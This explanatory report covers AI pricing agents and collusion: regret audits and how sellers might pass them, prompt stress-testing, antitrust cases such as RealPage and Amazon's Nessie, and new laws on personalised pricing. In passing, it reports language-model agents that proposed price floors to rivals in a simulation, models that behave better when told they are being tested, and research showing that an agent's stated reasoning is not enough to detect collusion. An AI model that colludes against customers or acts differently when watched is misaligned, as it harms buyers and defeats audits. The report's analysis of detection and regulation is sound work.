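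Suppose both sellers in the standard market charge 1.47 in 40 rounds and 1.70 in 60 rounds. At 1.47, neither seller could have earned more by changing its price. At 1.70, each seller earned 30.4 a round but could have earned 32.1 by charging 1.57. Over the 100 rounds, each seller therefore missed an average gain of about 1.0 a round.

The regulator sets a threshold for regret. A seller with regret below the threshold and good records will very probably pass, and a seller with regret at least twice the threshold will very probably fail. Between those levels, the outcome is uncertain. With a threshold of 0.4, the seller in this example would very probably fail if the regulator knew its costs.

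The audit has to check each price separately. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that recognises buyers with little to spend and charges them 0.30, while charging everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for everyone would have earned more, so the seller would pass a weaker test that checked only for that. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and the full audit detects this. Nisan and Zerah proved more generally that algorithms that do as well as the best single price can still reach very high prices together, while algorithms that eliminate regret as defined here cannot.

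#### What the audit needs and where it fails

The auditor needs only a log of the seller's prices, its sales and the probability with which the software chose each price, not the software's code or rivals' records. The auditor uses the log to estimate what other prices would have earned, so the software sometimes has to try other prices at random. An ordinary LLM agent just outputs a price, so a firm would have to add this random testing. The original method required every possible price to have some chance of being chosen in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) relaxes this requirement, so more kinds of software can be audited.

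The audit's biggest weakness is that the regulator may know only a range for the seller's cost. The audit then uses whichever cost in that range makes regret smallest. A seller that always charges 1.70 against a rival at 1.70 has no regret if its cost is 1.26, so it passes unless the regulator can rule out that cost.

A steady high price is easier to hide than a varying one, because when the price varies, a single cost has to explain all the seller's prices. In the example with two prices, no cost brings regret below about 0.45.

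This problem also appears in simulations. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes Q-learning agents that passed the audit because their prices looked like the competitive prices of sellers with higher costs. The paper says the audit can still identify sellers whose software makes statistical mistakes or learns strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies a rival's last move.

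*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* points to another way to pass. A regulator has to allow some regret because honest sellers also make mistakes. Sellers who coordinate the timing of their price changes may stay within that allowance, at least if the ordinary variation in prices comes from such mistakes.

The audit can also fail sellers who don't collude. The GPT-5-mini agents that charged 1.04 after the instruction not to collude earned 2.2 a round, but either could have earned about 7.8 by charging 1.33. They would fail an audit using their true cost, although their low prices benefited customers. Hartline and colleagues accept such failures because good algorithms that pass are available, but a regulator would probably not want to punish low prices.

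In Brown and MacKay's market with a fast firm and a slow one, the audit would flag the slow firm instead of the fast one, whose speed pushed both prices up. The slow firm charges 1.50 because it expects the fast firm to follow. With the fast firm's price held at 1.25, the slow firm would have earned more by charging about 1.13, so it has regret. The fast firm has none, because 1.25 is its best response to 1.50.

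#### Whether algorithms can avoid sharing information

Some laws and proposals would instead stop competitors' algorithms from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) that banning every kind of exchange, including exchange through prices, would conflict with learning to compete.

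They call information valuable if a player can use it to earn more than any single fixed choice would have earned. An algorithm without regret uses all the information its past choices reveal. They prove that when any such algorithm plays any opponent from a broad class of learners, play in some games never settles into a pattern free of valuable information. Forbidding valuable information would therefore forbid this kind of learning in those games.

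The proof applies to games constructed for the purpose, and the paper acknowledges that learning algorithms reach the ordinary competitive outcome in some pricing games. That outcome contains no valuable information, because a single fixed price does as well as anything else. Nisan and Zerah's result covers the standard market, so algorithms there can end up competing without valuable information. The argument is a good reason not to demand complete independence between algorithms in every market, but it is a much weaker objection to a narrower rule, such as a ban on feeding rivals' confidential data into pricing software.

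### Testing prompts before use

The CMA warns that a traditional audit of an algorithm might not be enough for language models. It suggests that firms consider "linguistic stress testing" of their prompts, but doesn't set a pass mark. A firm could run its agent in a simulated market with many versions of its prompt, and reject any version that leads to prices well above the competitive level. It could also make a simulated rival cut its price and see whether the agent retaliates.

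Small changes in a prompt's wording matter enough to make testing worthwhile, and testing can be cheap. All of Garra's experiments together cost about $100. A firm needs only the model, its prompt and a simulated market, although simulating a market like its own would require estimates of costs and demand.

A few runs can miss a problem. If a prompt leads to high prices in one run out of ten, there is a 48% chance that seven runs will all miss the problem. Hartline, Long and Zhang object more generally that no test can cover every situation that pricing software will meet, and that software can behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Some language models already behave better when told they are being tested.

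In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found across nine language models that reading an agent's stated reasoning isn't enough on its own to detect collusion.

Stress tests can also raise false alarms, because the result depends on the simulated rivals. In Lee's experiment, prices were much higher in markets with only Claude agents than in markets that mixed Claude with three other companies' models. A firm that tests its agent only against copies of itself might reject a prompt that would be harmless among its actual competitors. To avoid this, the firm would need to know which models its competitors use, and they have no reason to disclose that.

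## Court cases, laws and regulators' guidance

In most countries a high price isn't illegal in itself, so competition authorities normally have to prove that firms agreed to keep prices up. Pricing agents can reach high prices without any such agreement. Personalised prices have mostly been legal too, but since 2025 several American states and cities have passed laws that restrict them or require sellers to disclose them.

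### Why competition law turns on an agreement

The main American law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU and UK law ban both agreements and "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate after some contact without reaching an agreement.

In the US, it is a crime for the owners of two petrol stations on the same road to agree by phone to raise prices by 5 cents. If one owner raises the price and the other sees the sign and matches it, both are usually within the law, although drivers pay the same extra 5 cents. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a lawsuit must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel behaviour.

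In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defence of the rule that tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to, isn't illegal. He argued that any sensible firm considers how its rivals will react, and a court can't order it to stop. The court could only order a lower price, which would turn judges into price regulators. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms which hold prices up together choose to do so, and that courts could punish them like any other cartel. Courts adopted Turner's view, and in 2015 Posner, by then a judge, ruled for the phone companies in a case about text-message prices because tacit collusion isn't illegal.

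Pricing software weakens Turner's argument, since a court could order a firm to change its program without choosing a price for it.

### Software that carries out a human cartel

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described four situations in which pricing software can lead to collusion, and the CMA uses them in its guidance. In the simplest, people form a cartel and use software to carry it out.

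In a 2016 British case, two sellers of posters and frames, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site unless another seller was cheaper, and had set their repricing software to follow the agreement. The CMA fined Trod £163,371. GB eye was not fined because it had reported the cartel. The software made the cartel easier to run, but the legal question was simple because the two firms had made an ordinary agreement.

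### A shared supplier

Rivals can also coordinate through a company that serves them all. The Lithuanian case *Eturas* involved the kind of limit firms put on their own software. In 2011 the operator of an online booking system sent the travel agencies that used it a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, and changed the system to apply the cap. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that agencies could be presumed to have taken part if they knew of the message, but not merely because they had received it. An agency could avoid the presumption by distancing itself from the message, for example by objecting.

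The largest American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents. The US Department of Justice sued it in 2024, alleging that the software let landlords share sensitive rent data and align their prices, as Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, recount. The settlement proposed in November 2025 includes these terms:

- When it calculates a rent, the software may not use competing landlords' non-public data.
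- RealPage may train its models on such data only when the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate location effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage has to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competing users' rents.
- It must stop surveying landlords for sensitive data and accept a court-appointed monitor.

RealPage paid the government no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Competing landlords can still use the same software, so if its model tends to recommend high rents, the settlement wouldn't stop them from charging similarly high rents. It does end the exchange of recent confidential data, which was the clearest legal problem.

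In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. The guests had sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed pricing software from a company called Cendyn. Each hotel had chosen the software independently, and the guests didn't claim on appeal that it pooled the hotels' confidential data. Buying the same tool as a competitor is therefore not enough to break Section 1, at least in the western states that this court covers.

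American regulators had taken a stricter position in a separate hotel case. In March 2024 the FTC and the Department of Justice told the court that hotels "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws", as quoted by Jain and Kiran. They argued that an agreement to use a shared algorithm can be illegal even if each hotel remains free to reject the algorithm's prices. The two positions are compatible because the agencies still assumed an agreement.

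The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expects firms to ask where their software's price recommendations come from. The CMA says a firm may break the law if it could reasonably expect that its software draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it. The software's supplier can be liable too. A firm that reports such an exchange of information can now apply for leniency, and informants can earn up to £250,000 for reporting a cartel.

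#### New York's and California's laws on shared algorithms

New York's law, part of the state's antitrust statute, took effect in December 2025 and covers only rented homes. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from two or more landlords and uses it to recommend rents, lease terms or occupancy levels. It is stricter than the RealPage settlement because it doesn't exempt public data. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech.

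California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The law bans using such an algorithm in a conspiracy, which was probably already illegal. It also bans coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's prices, which is a newer prohibition. Plaintiffs can bring a case more easily because they no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies from $1 million to $6 million.

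Neither law would reach two shops with separate LLM agents that only watch each other's public prices.

### Reactions that a rival can predict

In the next situation Ezrachi and Stucke describe, each firm sets its own prices but knows how its rivals' software will respond. The main case of this kind is the FTC's claim about an Amazon program called Nessie.

In its 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Amazon's Nessie program predicted which products' prices other online shops would match. Amazon allegedly raised those prices and kept them high once the other shops' software followed. The FTC puts the extra profit at more than $1 billion. Amazon says Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it scrapped the program years ago because it didn't work as intended.

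This resembles the resetting strategy on Amazon's marketplace, where a seller raises its price because it expects rivals' programs to follow. Nobody has to agree to anything or punish anyone, so the FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't require an agreement. A judge refused to dismiss the claim in 2024, and the trial was scheduled for February 2027.

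If the FTC wins, it will be able to challenge some high prices without proving an agreement. But the court would need to distinguish Nessie from a petrol station owner who raises a price hoping the station opposite will follow. Amazon's scale and its systematic search for products on which rivals would match a price rise may be enough to distinguish the two, but those factors would give smaller firms only a vague idea of what is legal.

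### Independent AI agents

The law is least settled when each firm uses its own agent and no person intends to collude. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the FTC, suggested that if "a guy named Bob" isn't allowed to do something, an algorithm probably isn't either.

An employee who emailed rivals to propose a price floor, as several models did in the simulated vending competition, would be in legal trouble. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm like an employee or outside consultant under the firm's control, and hold the firm liable for what it does. No well-known court decision has yet applied this rule to an agreement made entirely by language models.

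Comparing a pricing algorithm to a person named Bob doesn't help with tacit collusion, because Bob may lawfully watch a competitor's prices and match them. If two GPT-5.2 agents keep prices high by matching each other's cuts, American law offers no clear basis for a case. Section 5 of the FTC Act might apply, but neither firm would have planned anything like Amazon's Nessie pricing algorithm.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also investigate a whole market and order remedies for coordination without proving that the firms reached an understanding. A market investigation is slower than catching a cartel and doesn't punish past conduct, but it suits cases where buyers pay too much even though no firm broke the law.

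Firms remain responsible for understanding their pricing tools. The CMA advises them to train staff and, where needed, audit the data and methods behind their prices, including those of an outside supplier. Ignoring this advice does not in itself break the law. Breaking competition law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of a firm's annual turnover, and individuals can face fines, disqualification as directors or criminal conviction.

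Jain and Kiran, two software engineers, want regulators to go further. They propose that firms disclose their pricing agents' prompts, say whether the agents can see competitors' information, and test different wordings of the prompts before using them. They also want guidance on when using similar prompts creates legal risk for firms, and protection for firms that decide independently.

Jain and Kiran's own experiment gives these rules little support. Two firms run by Google's Gemini chose how much to make of two products over ten rounds. With a prompt about efficiency, each firm specialised in one product after two rounds. With a prompt about dominating the competitor, they had only partly specialised after five. Jain and Kiran call this specialisation collusion, but firms can also specialise because it is cheaper, and the article doesn't report whether prices or profits rose above the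 competitive level. Disclosure alone may not help much, since wording that looked harmless changed GPT-4's prices.

### Harrington's proposal to ban certain algorithms

In the 2018 article *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing rules that support collusion, whether or not anyone agreed to use them. Courts look for an agreement partly because they can't observe the strategy in a manager's head. They can examine a program's strategy, however, by reading its code or by feeding it prices and recording its responses.

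To decide which rules to ban, researchers would:

1. Run learning algorithms in a simulated market until some sessions end with high prices and others with competitive ones.
2. Look for properties that are common in the programs from the first group and rare in the second, such as punishing a rival's price cut.
3. Test what happens to prices, and to the benefits of the software, when programs with those properties are forbidden.

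Suppose 80% of the high-price programs cut their prices sharply after a rival's cut, compared with 10% of the competitive ones. That response would be a good candidate for a ban. If 60% of the competitive programs also responded that way, the ban would affect many programs that weren't keeping prices high.

Pricing software that isn't colluding can appear to be, as experiments with language models later confirmed. A ban on algorithms that punish rivals for cutting prices would also miss bandit algorithms, which reach high prices without such punishment. Regulators could widen the ban, but it would then cover ordinary price matching, which often benefits buyers.

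Another objection is that a person could lawfully follow the same strategy that the law forbids a program to use. Harrington answers that the law allows human strategies because courts can't observe them reliably, not because they are harmless.

Harrington's proposal is much harder to apply to language models. A Q-learning agent has a finished table that an investigator can test row by row. An LLM agent's response depends on the model, the prompt, its notes and the price history, so a new model version or one new sentence in the prompt could make an earlier clean result unreliable. Hartline and colleagues' regret audit avoids this problem by checking the prices an agent charged, but it needs good estimates of the seller's costs. Harrington's proposal seems best suited to fixed rules and simple learning algorithms, where the strategy stays the same long enough to test.

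### Laws that restrict personalised prices

Lawmakers have moved faster on personalised prices. American state lawmakers introduced more than 40 bills on dynamic pricing in 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Some of the bills also use that term for personalised pricing. The table covers four of the main American measures.

| Measure | Scope | Main exceptions | Maximum civil penalty | Status |
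|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure law | Sellers that use algorithms and personal data to set prices must show a notice | Insurers, many financial firms, some subscriber discounts, ride fares based on distance and time | $1,000 per violation | In force since 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland's Protection From Predatory Pricing Act | Food retailers and delivery services may not use personal data to charge more for covered food | Buyer's consent and others | $10,000 per violation, $25,000 for repeat violators | In force since 1 October 2026 |
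| New York State's One Fair Price Act | Bans personalised pricing online and in shops | Loyalty schemes, coupons, discounts for groups such as veterans, insurance, some credit decisions | $5,000, then $20,000 or the profit from the violation if higher | Passed in June 2026; the governor has until 31 December to act |
| New York City bill | Bans personalised pricing by firms based in the city or selling to people there | Similar discounts, insurance, prices based on credit reports | $1,000 per violation | Passed 44–5 on 12 November 2026; awaiting the mayor's signature |

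New York law currently requires the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". In October 2025 a federal judge dismissed a retailers' association's claim that this requirement violated free speech. If the governor signs the new act, a ban on personalized pricing will replace the notice, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The act would also require firms whose algorithms change prices more than once a day without using personal data to disclose that they do so, how often prices may change, and why.

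The governor had still not signed the act in mid-November. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that supporters fear the governor will weaken it, because New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. Lawmakers had already removed a provision letting individuals sue, and American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026), which supports the act, asks the governor to restore it.

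The mayor had not yet signed or vetoed the New York City bill on 4 December, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports it, and under the city's charter it becomes law without his signature if he does nothing for 30 days. It would take effect a year after becoming law. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of its text. A bookshop could give a discount to a teacher who asks for one, but it couldn't infer from browsing history that a customer teaches. An opt-in loyalty scheme could reward past purchases if the shop doesn't combine them with other personal data.

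The bill would also make violations easier to find by requiring firms that use personalised pricing or custom discounts to have a procedure for customers to ask what personal data affected a price, and how. A firm with fewer than 15 locations nationwide that trades mainly from premises in the city could avoid a fine for a first violation by correcting it and refunding customers within 30 days.

A $1,000 fine is large compared with most overcharges. The lowest and highest egg prices in the Instacart test differed by 80 cents. If a seller illegally gained that much on each carton, the fine would cancel the gain even if the city caught only one violation in 1,250.

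Maryland's law is narrower and leaves enforcement to state regulators, as Morgan Lewis' *Maryland Enacts HB 895, Becoming First State to Restrict Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains. The law also restricts the use of data about protected groups. Consumer Reports thinks its loopholes and weak enforcement make it unlikely to protect shoppers. Other critics object that nobody has observed the harm it targets in markets as competitive as groceries, according to DLA Piper.

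Connecticut restricts personalised food prices and requires disclosure of other personalised prices. New Jersey also has a ban, and in October 2026 Seattle became the first American city with one. Seattle's August proposal covered prices that grocers set for individual shoppers, online and in store, according to GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores*.

### Rules that require disclosure

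The FTC says it has no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. In August 2026 it proposed a policy statement on how it would apply the existing ban on unfair or deceptive practices to such pricing. Under the proposal, where people reasonably expect a price not to depend on their data, the seller should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data used.

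The FTC's draft doesn't make all personalised pricing illegal, as Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) points out. The draft's examples of pricing that raises concern include a delivery company that charges more to people who seem unable to leave home, and a ride-hailing company that charges more when a rider's data suggest a medical emergency. The FTC leaves open whether such prices could be unfair even with full disclosure. It had not published a final version by 14 November. A first violation usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks the order.

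Since May 2022, EU law has required traders selling online to tell consumers before they buy if the price was personalised using automated decision-making. The rule doesn't cover prices that only follow market demand, and it doesn't require traders to explain which data they used. Countries can set their own penalties, but for widespread violations that several national authorities pursue together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned. EU privacy law separately limits how traders may collect and use the data.

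### Whether to ban or disclose

Supporters of bans often start from privacy. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told New York's council that using people's personal information to set their prices is unfair in itself. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026), who heads the city agency that would enforce the ban, also argued that big companies can compete by collecting ever more data, which small shops can't afford to do.

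The other main argument for a ban is that shoppers can't protect themselves from personalised prices because, as Neil Saunders told Marketplace, it is very hard to know when they are seeing one.

The evidence that ban supporters cite is less solid. One of their best-known examples is a television whose price in Target's app changed by $100 with the shopper's location, but accounts conflict over where Target charged more. The New York City Council's press release says the price rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when the shopper reached the car park. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports the lower price inside the shop and the higher one in the car park. Smalley describes a lawsuit, which Target settled for $5 million, that alleged lower prices in the car park than in the shop. The council wrote of its bills that it wants to act before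 the practice spreads, which would be its answer to doubts about how common the practice is.

Disclosure leaves useful discounts in place. The FTC argues that informed shoppers could use a private browsing window or avoid the retailer. But buyers can't tell from New York's one-sentence notice whether they are paying more or less than others, and a notice is little use in a district with only one shop. The FTC's draft would give buyers more information, but the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, replied that a shopping page has limited space for detailed explanations.

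#### The objection about discounts

Business groups warn that bans will end discounts that help people with less money. NetChoice (2026), which represents technology companies, argues that the city bill's definition is broad enough to cover everyday personalised discounts. Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) predicts that firms facing different city and state rules would stop using customer data to set prices in New York altogether. An Uber spokesperson told Kim that small restaurants would suffer, because Uber Eats lets them offer discounts based on people's searches and past orders.

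Julie Menin, the bill's sponsor, replied that it wouldn't affect discounts, but that claim is too broad. The bill protects loyalty rewards and discounts for groups such as veterans, but a discount based on someone's search history doesn't seem to fit any of the listed exceptions. The restaurants could still offer the same discount to everyone, or to members of a loyalty scheme, although this would cost them more because some of those customers would have ordered anyway.

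The field experiment with ZipRecruiter supports part of the objection, since most customers would have been better off with personalised prices than with the most profitable single price. But those customers were businesses, and pricing software may charge the most to poor shoppers with only one shop nearby. A ban would therefore end discounts for some poorer buyers and surcharges for others, and nobody has measured which group is larger.

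Maryland tries to preserve personalised discounts by banning only higher personalised prices. Suppose a shop wants to charge one customer $10 and another $12. It breaks the rule if it lists $10 and adds a $2 surcharge for the second customer, but it may comply if it lists $12 and gives the first customer $2 off, although both customers pay the same in each case. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests comparing personalised prices with the retailer's real internal baseline price. This would reveal a list price that hardly anyone pays, but a regulator would need the retailer's records to find the baseline.

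### Harms that the rules leave uncovered

The widest gap in the law is for high prices that arise without an agreement. The new laws on shared algorithms don't cover separate agents that learn from public prices, and the bans on personalised pricing don't apply when every buyer pays the same high price. The UK's market investigations could address such cases, and the Nessie trial may show how far Section 5 can address them.

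Current and proposed laws only partly cover price swings. Many American states limit steep price rises for essential goods in emergencies, and the One Fair Price Act would require notice of frequent changes. Another New York City bill, which Levine supported in June, would let grocers raise an item's price no more than once in 24 hours. Germany has a similar rule for fuel stations, and petrol margins appeared to rise after it was introduced. Unlike the German rule, the New York bill wouldn't make every shop raise prices at the same hour. None of these rules requires the working price floor or ceiling that would have prevented the penny sales or the $23 million book.

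The new laws on price discrimination mostly depend on whether the seller used personal data. McDonald's can charge different prices in two neighbourhoods as long as everyone in the same restaurant pays the same. The New York council cited price gaps of up to 23% on a grocery delivery platform, which matches the gap in the Instacart tests. If Instacart assigned those prices at random, as it says, the city's ban probably wouldn't cover them, unless a court decided that keeping a customer's account in one test group counts as using personal data.
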